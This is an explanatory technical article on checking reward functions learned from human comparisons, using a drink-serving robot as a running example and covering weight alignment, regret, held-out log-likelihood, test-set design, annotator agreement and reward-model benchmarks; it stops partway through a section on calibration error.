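# Checking a reward function learned from human preferences: held-out log-likelihood and ratings of the optimised behaviour

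## The reward function and the two measures

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible behaviour of a machine, with higher numbers for better behaviour. A planner or a training procedure then looks for behaviour that scores well. Engineers can write the rule by hand for some tasks, but many tasks depend on what a particular person likes. For those, engineers usually infer the rule from the person's judgements, which is called reward learning. Robots learn individual users' tastes in this way. Language models use the same approach on a far larger scale. A neural network called the reward model learns from people's comparisons of written answers, and the language model is then trained against its scores. In both settings, it is hard to check whether the inferred rule is any good, because the rule it is supposed to match exists only in someone's head, if it exists at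 all.

### A robot that serves drinks

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with a single arm) learn how a particular customer wanted a drink brought to them. Customers may disagree about which drink to bring, how fast the arm should move, and whether it should pass over the stove, where it might catch the handle of a pan.

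A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up one complete piece of robot behaviour, in this case a single drink delivery. The sequence is too long for people to judge item by item, so designers summarise it in a short list of numbers called features. The drink task has eight. Two record the speed of the robot's hand and the greatest height it reaches, each on a four-step scale from 0 to 1. The other six are either 0 or 1. Three of these are for orange juice, water and milk, and the other three record the orientation of the pan, whether the drink travels behind the pan or over it, and whether the robot hits the pan.

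If φ(ξ) stands for the features of a trajectory ξ, the usual assumption is that the customer's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w₈φ₈(ξ)

The weights w differ from one customer to the next. A juice lover, for example, puts a weight of +2 on orange juice, −1 on speed and 0 on everything else. For this customer, juice served at full speed earns a reward of 2 − 1 = 1, juice at the slowest setting earns 2, and water at the slowest setting earns 0.

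A weighted sum is a fairly restrictive assumption. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a Gaussian process, a flexible method of curve fitting, for a robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A linear reward would have needed several features, such as the distance to each target, but the Gaussian process needed only the speed and angle of the shot. Most of what follows also applies to such functions, except the measures that compare weights, because these functions have no weights.

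The optimiser takes a set of weights and returns the trajectory that scores highest under them. Usually a motion planner searches for this trajectory. Wilde and colleagues had prepared 120 trajectories in advance, so they could find the best one by scoring them all. For the juice lover, the optimiser returns the slow juice trajectory.

### From answers to weights

The robot does not know w at the start, and it cannot simply ask the customer for it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* that people find it hard to say how much numerical reward a trajectory should get. Comparing trajectories is easier, so in each query the robot shows the customer two trajectories, A and B, and the customer picks one.

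People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the robot needs a model of how often a person with given weights would pick A. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Let A be fast juice and B slow water. For the juice lover the rewards are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1 and the probability of choosing the juice is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Someone who prefers A will still pick B roughly one time in four. As the two rewards approach each other, the probability falls towards one half, which fits experience. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question to which hardly anyone could give a useful reply.

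Some versions of the model, including the one in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), divide the reward difference by a temperature β, which represents how noisily the person answers. With β = 2 the probability of 0.73 drops to 0.62, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 0.88. Doubling both β and every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or answers carefully.

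Other models of the answers include the probit model, which passes the reward difference through the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, and the slider model of Wilde and colleagues. In the slider model, the person marks how strongly they prefer an option, and the mark is proportional to the reward difference, up to a cut-off, plus Gaussian noise. Bradley-Terry is still a common default, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on it. All these models depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes no prediction, so a person's answers can determine a reward function only up to an added constant.

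The robot then learns by Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at first: the juice lover, and a speed hater with +1 on juice and −2 on speed. Offered fast juice or slow water, the speed hater takes the juice with probability 0.27, because fast juice is now worth 1 − 2 = −1. When the customer takes the juice, the juice lover's probability rises to 0.73 and the speed hater's falls to 0.27. The robot uses these probabilities as the starting point for the next update. The distribution after all the training answers is the posterior.

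Real tasks have a continuum of candidate weight vectors, so software represents the posterior by a sample of them. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard random-walk method. In the drink study, Wilde and colleagues optimised a reward function that used the average weights under the posterior, but they computed predictions by averaging over the whole posterior. Checking the robot's behaviour therefore tests something slightly different from checking the predictions.

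### Why nobody can look up the true reward

The learned weights can't be checked against the customer's real ones, because no record of those exists. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's reward function as something one can infer through interaction but not observe directly. Wilde and colleagues allow that a user might attend to features the robot lacks, might not follow a linear rule, or might be unsure. In the first two cases there is no correct w for the robot to find, though some values of w may work better than others.

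Researchers get round this by simulating users. They draw a weight vector at random, treat it as the true one, and have a program answer the queries as a person with those weights would. Wilde and colleagues ran 284 such simulations for each method in a driving task, and Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users, each ranking four trajectories at a time over 30 rounds. Dennler and colleagues also had real people teach a robot arm to hand them objects, and there they could no longer assume they knew the true reward.

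One way to know the true reward in a study with real participants is to assign it to them. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, and showed each of them a picture of the correct arrangement. The researchers had chosen the arrangement, so they knew the true weights. However, this design tests how well people can convey a goal that somebody else has set, whereas the drink customer has a preference of their own, and nobody knows its true weights.

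### Three families of measure

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how researchers in human-robot interaction score a learned reward function and sorts the measures into three groups.

**Parameter-based measures** compare the learned weights with the true ones. The most common is weight alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

alignment = (ŵ · w\*) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w\*‖)

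Here ŵ is the learned vector and w\* the true one. The value runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that they point the same way. The vectors' lengths do not affect it, which is sensible because multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change which trajectory has the highest reward. If the customer is the juice lover, (2, −1), and the robot has learned the speed hater's weights, (1, −2), the alignment is 4/5, or 0.8.

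Researchers compute this measure in different ways. Wilde and colleagues define it for a single estimate, whereas Bıyık and colleagues average it over the posterior sample. Mirenzi and Admoni also average, because after one well-aimed answer the posterior mean can point in exactly the right direction while the learner is still very uncertain, and an average over the posterior reflects that uncertainty. The other measure in this family is the mean squared error of the weights.

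**Reward-based measures** score the behaviour that the learned weights produce, not the weights themselves. The evaluator optimises a trajectory under the learned weights, then scores it with the true weights. Relative reward is that score divided by the best achievable true score, and relative regret is 1 minus the relative reward. Absolute regret is the best achievable score minus the score obtained, so 0 is perfect. If the robot has the sign of the speed weight wrong and rushes the juice to the juice lover, it earns a true reward of 1 when 2 was achievable. Its relative reward is therefore 0.5 and its absolute regret is 1.

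Relative reward is a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies. If 10 is added to every reward, which no comparison could detect, the same rushed juice scores 11 out of 12, or 0.92, while the regret is still 1. Wilde and Alonso-Mora tell evaluators to invert the ratio when rewards are negative and to normalise when they can take either sign. Bewley and colleagues instead divide the loss in true reward by the loss that a randomly acting policy would incur, which gives the scale a fixed point at each end.

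**Predictive measures** compare the learned function's predictions with a person's answers to queries that the robot did not train on. Accuracy is the share of these held-out comparisons in which the function scores the chosen option higher. Held-out log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to the person's answers, so it also reflects how confident each prediction was. A more recent related measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), compares how a person and a reward function order the same pairs of behaviours.

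In practice, the families differ in what the evaluator has to know. Alignment, weight error, relative reward and regret all contain w\*, so they can be used only in simulations and in the rare study that assigns participants their goal. Bewley and colleagues, who tested their method on simulated preferences, remark that most of their quantitative measures would be undefined with human teachers. Predictive measures need only a person's answers, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider them suitable for user studies, though they add that such measures are indirect and depend on which queries the evaluator held out. When w\* is known, an evaluator can use several families together. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on reward models, lists accuracy, log-loss (the log-likelihood with its sign reversed) and squared weight error among its measures, on a test set of 10,000 pairs.

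So with real people, only one of the three families can be used unchanged. The reward-based family can be adapted, because a customer who cannot state the true reward of the optimised trajectory can still watch the robot carry it out and rate it. Wilde and Alonso-Mora, who deal mostly with simulation, do not list such ratings among their measures. The drink study used them alongside the log-likelihood. Each participant answered ten queries for each learning method, rated the trajectory that scored highest under the function learned from those answers, and answered ten further queries for validation.

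An evaluator can therefore ask two questions about any reward function learned from real people: whether it predicts held-out judgements, and whether people like the behaviour it produces. The answers can differ. The juice lover's weights and the speed hater's both lead the optimiser to slow orange juice, so a customer would rate the two results identically. But the probability of choosing fast juice over slow water is 0.73 under the juice lover's weights and 0.27 under the speed hater's.

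## Collecting the judgements to test on

The choice between fast juice and slow water distinguishes the juice lover from the speed hater, but many other questions do not. For example, both prefer slow juice to slow water, so a test made up of such questions would give the two reward functions the same accuracy. The result also depends on who answers the questions, in what form and how consistently.

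### Whose answers

If a reward function describes one person's taste, that person has to answer the test questions. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers how a simulated car should behave while another car changes lanes nearby. Each driver answered 100 training questions and then 75 test questions, and the researchers learned a separate reward function for each driver.

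An evaluator can spoil held-out answers without noticing, by using them to choose between models. In Katz and colleagues' study, part of each driver's reward function was a small neural network, and two training runs on the same answers give different networks. They ran the training 40 times on the first 70 answers and kept the five networks that best predicted the remaining 30. Accuracy on those 30 would look too good because they had helped to select the networks, so the researchers reported accuracy on the 75 test answers, which were not used in the selection. Other settings, such as a noise level, also need to be chosen without the test answers. Wilde and colleagues set the noise level of their slider model using the answers of three pilot participants, before the main study began.

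Reward models for language models usually learn from a pool of annotators, so the evaluator has to decide whether to hold out individual comparisons or whole annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored personal facts about them and the other did not. The researchers trained on four fifths of the people, tested on the remaining fifth, and rotated until everyone had been in the test group. If one person's judgements are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by learning that person's habits, without learning anything that holds for other people.

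The same researchers prevented two further leaks between the training and test data. A language model had proposed the criteria for scoring answers after seeing examples of people's choices. The researchers repeated this step for every split using only the training participants' choices, because otherwise the test participants' choices would have shaped the criteria. They also left out 75 comparisons that people had answered a second time, since these could have put copies of training questions in the test set.

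*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits by prompt instead. Sixteen experts compared pairs of long AI-written reports, each pair answering one research query, and a tenth of the queries went into the test set. The same pool of experts judged the training and test queries, so the test can show that a model copes with new queries, but not that it would agree with a new expert. To support both claims, an evaluator has to hold out people and prompts together.

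### Which pairs

Wilde and colleagues drew their ten test questions at random from the possible pairs of drink deliveries, so no learning method influenced the choice. Many methods pick each training question according to what is still uncertain about the reward function, and a test built from such questions would be skewed towards whatever was hard for one particular method. Katz and colleagues used a method of this kind for training, so the 100 training questions differed from driver to driver, but the 75 test questions were the same for all 15 drivers. If one driver's reward function scores higher than another's, it is not because the first driver was given easier test pairs.

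A random sample also has the faults of the collection it comes from. Bıyık and colleagues generated trajectories for two simulated tasks by feeding in random control inputs. In the driving task, most of the cars jittered slightly forwards and backwards. In the other task, a robot had to hit a falling capsule into a basket, but it usually missed the capsule. If test pairs were drawn uniformly from these trajectories, most would compare two trajectories in which little happened.

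The researchers therefore thinned the collection by Poisson disk sampling, which treats each trajectory as a point whose coordinates are its features. The procedure considers the points one at a time and keeps a point only if its distance from every point already kept exceeds a threshold. If there are two features, the threshold is 0.5 and the first point kept is (0, 0), the procedure rejects (0.1, 0.2), which is 0.22 away, and keeps (0.4, 0.5), which is 0.64 away. This reduces hundreds of near-identical misses to a handful while keeping the unusual trajectories. In one example, the researchers reduced 1,000 capsule trajectories to 20. They recorded the simulated user's noiseless answer to every possible pair in the test set, which for 20 trajectories would mean 190 questions.

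The way the test set is sampled can change which method looks better. A learner that asks random questions trains mostly on uninformative pairs, so it does well on a test full of them. Bıyık and colleagues warn that if the test set keeps too many trajectories, random questioning will seem as good as their active method, or even better. If it keeps too few, the results vary a lot. Poisson disk sampling also depends on the units of the features, since doubling the scale of one feature changes which trajectories survive. It suits simulated users, who can answer any number of questions, whereas the real people in the mini-golf study each answered five random test questions.

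A diverse set gives every region of behaviour equal weight, but the optimiser picks the behaviour that the learned reward function scores highest, so mistakes there decide what the robot does. Suppose a third of the drink deliveries bring juice. Then only about one random pair in nine compares two juice deliveries, and those are the comparisons that matter for the juice lover. Random pairs can also underrate a method that concentrates on the highest-scoring behaviour. In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues tried a learner that asks only about trajectories that would be optimal for somebody. It predicted random test pairs less well than a learner that had asked random questions. The researchers attribute this to how little information it had gathered about comparably good or bad trajectories.

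Some of the test pairs should therefore come from the optimised region. To do this without favouring any learner, Katz and colleagues drew weight vectors at random and searched for a trajectory that scored as high as possible under each one, so every car in the test set drove in a way that someone might want. They had seen a method that maximised information alone offer a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into its neighbour and one that leaves the road and reverses. An evaluator can also add trajectories produced by optimising the competing reward functions. These pairs are best scored separately, because in a large random set they would barely affect the average.

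### In what format

The drink study used two formats, a choice with an "about equal" option and a slider with 21 positions. A slider answer carries more information, but the format of the test may favour a learner trained on the same format. Wilde and colleagues had this problem. All ten of their test questions used the slider, and the reward functions trained on slider answers predicted the responses better. A good posterior should in principle predict answers in any format, but people may have habits with a slider, such as avoiding its ends, and a learner trained on slider answers could learn those habits along with the preference.

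To rule this out, the researchers rescored the 18 participants of their first experiment on a mixed test set of three slider answers and three choices. The choices had to come from the training data, so the researchers held out the last three of the ten and used the posterior that each method had reached after seven answers. Both slider-trained methods still predicted better than the choice-trained one, each with p < 0.05 (p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equal). The gap between actively chosen and random slider questions was no longer significant (p = 0.098), which is unsurprising with six test answers instead of ten. The check makes the slider habit a less likely explanation, but half of the mixed set is still slider answers. A separate score for the three choices would have been a stricter test, though a noisy one.

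Evaluators often drop "about equal" judgements when they measure accuracy, because a model hardly ever gives two options exactly the same score. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 usable judgements were ties, and the reward model was tested on only 291 pairs in which the person had called one answer "much better". Accuracy on a set like this applies only to clear cases.

### How many

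Suppose a reward function predicts 80% of the test answers correctly. The table gives Wilson 95% confidence intervals for its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| Test answers | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 75 | 60 | 70% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

A reward function that does no better than chance could still score 80% on five answers per person, as in the mini-golf study, or even on ten. Seventy-five answers are enough to draw some conclusions about an individual driver. Shorter tests are still useful when averaged over many people, although fifty answers from ten people usually carry less information than fifty from fifty people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many answers.

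Very large reward models are sometimes tested on few judgements. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model trained on more than five million human comparisons and tested it on between 120 and 376 human-labelled pairs in each of four domains, excluding ties. In mathematics, the model agreed with the human choice in 87.5% of 120 pairs, with an interval of 80% to 92%.

### How far people agree

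No model can predict every answer, because people contradict themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same chatbot answer in 51 of them, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". These figures are rough, and the interval for the 68% runs from 57% to 77% even if we treat the 75 answers as independent.

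The highest accuracy a model could reach may be above 68%. Suppose a person picks their favourite in each pair with probability q, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q = 0.8. A model that always picks the favourite would match the person's answers 80% of the time. It predicts them better than the person's own earlier answers do because those earlier answers are also noisy.

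But the same 68% self-agreement could also arise if the person is certain about 36% of the pairs and answers at random on the rest. The two sets of answers then agree with probability 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, and the best possible model is also right only 68% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give ceilings in between, so a self-agreement of 68% puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%.

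Agreement between different people sets a similar limit for shared reward models. Lv and colleagues had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.43 overall and ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

The researchers call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their own model reached 65.7%, and they attribute most of its errors to ambiguous pairs. However, the labels are majority votes, which vary less than single votes. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and two of the three sided with the label on the rest, so the average expert matched the label about 86% of the time (partly because each expert's own vote counted towards it). By the reasoning used above for self-agreement,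 the upper bound for predicting a three-person majority is anywhere between 71% and 92%, so the model may still have a good deal of room to improve.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers reflect no preference, because people often respond to be cooperative or make up a preference on the spot, influenced by the wording. They recommend repeating questions in a later session, rephrasing them and varying their order. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the labels in a test set can depend heavily on which annotators the evaluator includes.

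Consistency alone is not enough for a shared reward model, though. The same authors point out that two annotators may both pass every repeat test even if one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other always reads it as "emotionally supportive". This matters less for a personal reward function, because there is only one reading to learn.

### Two public test sets for language models

Developers who cannot collect fresh judgements can use a public test set. One of the best known, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty benchmarks for evaluating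 finished language models, because shared questions might otherwise explain a link between a reward model's score and the language model's later performance.

In five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the usual 50%. Most answers come from a pool of 20 language models, because reward models slightly favour text by the model they were built on. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, and the researchers checked every mathematics item by hand. Prompts in the sixth domain have several right answers, and a typical one asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones. The benchmark deliberately avoids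 matters of taste, so it cannot show whether a reward model has learned what people like.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes matters of taste. One part comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these contests so that 20 chosen models appeared equally often, removed personal data and harmful content, and kept 16,038 pairs with votes from 6,120 people. The accuracy calculation leaves out ties. Each vote comes from the visitor who wrote the prompt, so the preference is genuine in one sense. But nobody else judged the same pair, so the votes give no direct estimate of the ceiling on accuracy.

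The other part of PPE tests correctness, with prompts from five existing benchmarks whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 answers. The researchers discarded prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. This left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. The test resembles best-of-N selection and training, where a reward model also has to choose among many answers by the same model, and it includes mistakes that language models make naturally. Malik and colleagues object that developers also evaluate finished language models on the benchmarks that supplied the prompts, which risks contamination. The Arena part is easier to keep free of contamination, because Frick and colleagues can replace it with fresh votes at any time.

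## Computing and reading the held-out log-likelihood

Suppose the customer chose fast juice over slow water in one of the test answers. The juice lover's weights gave this choice a probability of 0.73, and the speed hater's gave it 0.27. Accuracy counts the juice lover's weights as correct on this answer and the speed hater's as wrong. The held-out log-likelihood instead uses the natural logarithm of each probability, which is −0.31 for the juice lover's weights and −1.31 for the speed hater's. An answer predicted with certainty would score 0.

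For a single fitted reward function r, the evaluator adds up the logarithms over all N test answers:

log-likelihood = ln P(y₁ | r) + … + ln P(y_N | r)

If d is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one, each term under the Bradley-Terry model is −ln(1 + exp(−d)). Programming the formula in exactly this form avoids a rounding error. For example, if the reward function favours the rejected option by 40, the term should be −40, but a program that first computes the probability of the rejected option will round it to 1, subtract it from 1 and take the logarithm of zero. Bıyık and colleagues used the probit model, where each term is ln Φ(d / (√2 σ)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how noisy the person's answers are.

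For a posterior, the evaluator has to average over the candidate weights. Wilde and colleagues averaged the probability of the whole validation set:

log-likelihood = ln E[P(validation answers | w)]

Here E stands for the average over the posterior, which the evaluator has in the form of M sampled weight vectors. For each sample j, they compute Lⱼ, the ordinary log-likelihood of all the test answers under those weights, and then combine the results:

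ln [(exp(L₁) + … + exp(L_M)) / M]

*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses the same estimate. Computing the formula directly fails on a long test set because the exponentials become too small. If two samples have log-likelihoods of −800 and −802, for example, double-precision arithmetic rounds both exponentials to zero. The log-sum-exp method avoids this by subtracting the largest L before exponentiating and adding it back at the end. Here it gives −800 + ln[(1 + e⁻²) / 2], or about −800.57.

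### Scoring the answers together or one at a time

The formula of Wilde and colleagues gives a joint score, because it takes the probability of all the answers together and averages it over the posterior samples. An evaluator could also average the probability of each answer separately and then add up the logarithms. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally weighted samples and the test has two answers. One sample gives each answer a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each a probability of 0.2. The joint probability is (0.81 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.425, so the joint score is ln 0.425 = −0.86. Each answer has an average probability of 0.55, so the per-answer score is 2 ln 0.55 = −1.20.

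The joint score is higher here because it updates the posterior after each test answer. The first answer has a probability of 0.55. After that answer, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the better sample from 0.5 to 0.82, so the second answer has a probability of 0.77, and their product is again 0.425. The joint score can also be lower than the per-answer score. If one sample gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the per-answer score is still −1.20, but the joint score falls to ln 0.18 = −1.71. For a single fitted reward function, the two scores are identical because there is no posterior to update.

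*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) explains what each score estimates. The average per-answer score estimates how well the model will predict one new answer, and it becomes more precise as the test set grows. The joint score can be read as an estimate of how well the model will predict a whole new set of N answers, but the whole test set then provides only one observation, so the estimate is very noisy.

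The choice matters more when the test answers are closely related. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (2020) found that on random batches of regression data, the per-answer scores determined the joint score almost entirely, because randomly chosen points were usually far apart and nearly uncorrelated. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) avoided this problem by building each batch from only two randomly chosen inputs. Learning methods that had looked alike on per-answer predictions then differed clearly on joint ones. Answers about drink deliveries should be strongly related even when the pairs are random, since they all depend on the same eight weights. The per-answer score is the more natural choice for a robot that will stop learning after training, while the joint score suits one that will keep updating. A study should state which score it used.

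### Why the logarithm

Some ways of scoring predicted probabilities favour exaggeration. Suppose a customer picks juice over water 70% of the time, and the score is the probability the model gave to the customer's answer. If the model predicts juice with probability q, its expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises with q, so the expected score is highest when q = 1.

If the true probability is 0.7 and the model states q, the expected logarithmic score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the score is highest. Stating the true probability gives an expected score of −0.61 per answer, compared with −0.69 for a guess of 0.5 and −0.76 for an overconfident 0.9, which is worse than guessing. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect to do better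 by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if they should expect to do worse with any other probability. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Meteorologists developed such rules to keep forecasters honest, but *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out that the same logic applies to fitted models, since only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

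Deshpande and colleagues show that, as the number of independent test answers grows, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A higher limiting value of the log-likelihood therefore means that the predictions are closer to the person's actual answering probabilities, even if the response model is wrong.

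Propriety guarantees that a perfect model ranks first, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. The Brier score is another strictly proper rule. For a two-way choice, it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the person's answer. The penalty for a single answer is therefore at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The table compares two made-up models on the same ten answers.

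| | Confident model | Cautious model | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the person's answers | 0.9 nine times, 0.001 once | 0.6 eight times, 0.4 twice | 0.5 ten times |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −7.86 | −5.92 | −6.93 |
| Total Brier score (lower is better) | 1.09 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The confident model has the best accuracy and the best Brier score, but a worse log-likelihood than a coin toss. Its one bad miss subtracts 6.91 from the total, about seven times as much as the other nine answers together. That penalty may be appropriate if the model will control a robot arm near a stove, but it is mostly an accident if the miss came from a customer who clicked the wrong button. It is therefore sensible to check the individual terms before trusting the total.

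If the model gives a probability of exactly zero to something the person then does, the held-out log-likelihood is minus infinity. Recalibrating the model afterwards may not help, because the usual methods leave a prediction of 0 at 0. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes this for a method based on log-odds. Response models therefore need some noise. Without it, one inconsistent answer could rule out every set of weights.

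### Comparing the score with guessing

A log-likelihood of −5.92 is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would have scored. For N answers with K response options each, guessing scores −N ln K, which is −6.93 for ten two-way choices. The "about equal" button raises K to 3, so the baseline for ten answers falls to −10.99. With the 21 positions of the drink study's slider, it falls to −30.4, and three of the study's five average log-likelihoods were below that.

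A pseudo-R² puts the score on a scale relative to the baseline:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood of guessing)

*Locomotion-dependent use of geometric and body cues in humans mapping 3D space*, a study of spatial memory, used pseudo-R² to check how well its models explained where people placed remembered objects. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the table, the cautious model has a value of 0.15 and the confident model has a value of −0.13.

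A pseudo-R² near 1 is unrealistic with human answers. If someone picks their favourite in each pair 80% of the time, a model that assigned exactly the right probabilities would average 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 per answer, a pseudo-R² of only 0.28. Uniform guessing can also be too easy a baseline for a slider. If a customer nearly always drags it to one end or the other, a model that had learned only this habit, and nothing about drinks, would beat the baseline comfortably. A stricter baseline would use how often people chose each position in the training answers.

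Dividing the log-likelihood by N gives the per-answer average, which allows a rough comparison between tests of different lengths. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the person's answers, which is 0.55 for the cautious model and 0.46 for the confident one.

Neither adjustment gives the log-likelihood an absolute meaning. Wilde and colleagues note that, unlike relative reward, it has no direct interpretation, and they recommend it for comparing methods. The comparison is reliable only when the methods are tested on the same answers and use the same response model. If one reward function is paired with a probit model and another with a slider model, a difference in score may come entirely from the response models.

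Mixing formats within one test is also a problem because formats with more options weigh more heavily in the total. In the mixed test set of Wilde and colleagues, guessing gives a log-likelihood of −9.1 on the three slider answers and −3.3 on the three choices, so the slider answers could affect the total much more. A separate pseudo-R² for each format would avoid this.

### Accuracy, rank agreement and calibration

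Accuracy is easier to explain than the log-likelihood, and a very confident wrong prediction lowers it no more than any other wrong prediction. But it treats a prediction of 51% and one of 99% alike. Bıyık and colleagues reported both accuracy and average log-likelihood for their simulations, so readers can see whether a method gets more answers right or only becomes more confident.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* measures rank agreement with Kendall's tau-b, a standard correlation for ranked data. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write it as follows:

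coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y₀ counts those that only the person rates as equal. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties it is (P − Q) / (P + Q), which equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it gives no information beyond the accuracy. With ties, it can differ from that value. If a customer answers ten questions and rates two pairs as equal, and the reward function has no ties and agrees with the customer on six of the other eight, the accuracy on those eight is 75%. That would give a coefficient of 0.5 without ties, but here the coefficient is 4 / √(8 × 10), or 0.45.

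The coefficient needs no probabilities, so it also works for hand-written reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. All 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Landers trained on these six participants' final weights landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The groups were very small, but the result suggests that a simple measure of agreement can help people design reward functions.

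The same researchers built a smooth version of the coefficient for training, which limits the penalty for a wrong prediction however confident it is. Most reward learning instead minimises cross-entropy, which is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed. They compared the two in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using 1,429 comparisons in which the preferred trajectory was always the one with the faster lap, and learned only the weight on progress along the track. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, and training with the bounded version gave 7.0. Cars trained with the larger weight averaged 271 seconds a lap, against 278 for the smaller one. The researchers explain that, under cross-entropy, the comparisons that the reward function got wrong had a strong influence on the weight, which eventually cancelled out the influence of the correct ones. Held-out log-likelihood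 is just as sensitive to wrong predictions when an evaluator uses it to choose between models.

Calibration concerns the probabilities alone. Among all the comparisons where a calibrated model gives an option a 70% chance, people pick that option 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the n predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions in each bin:

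calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency_b − average prediction_b|

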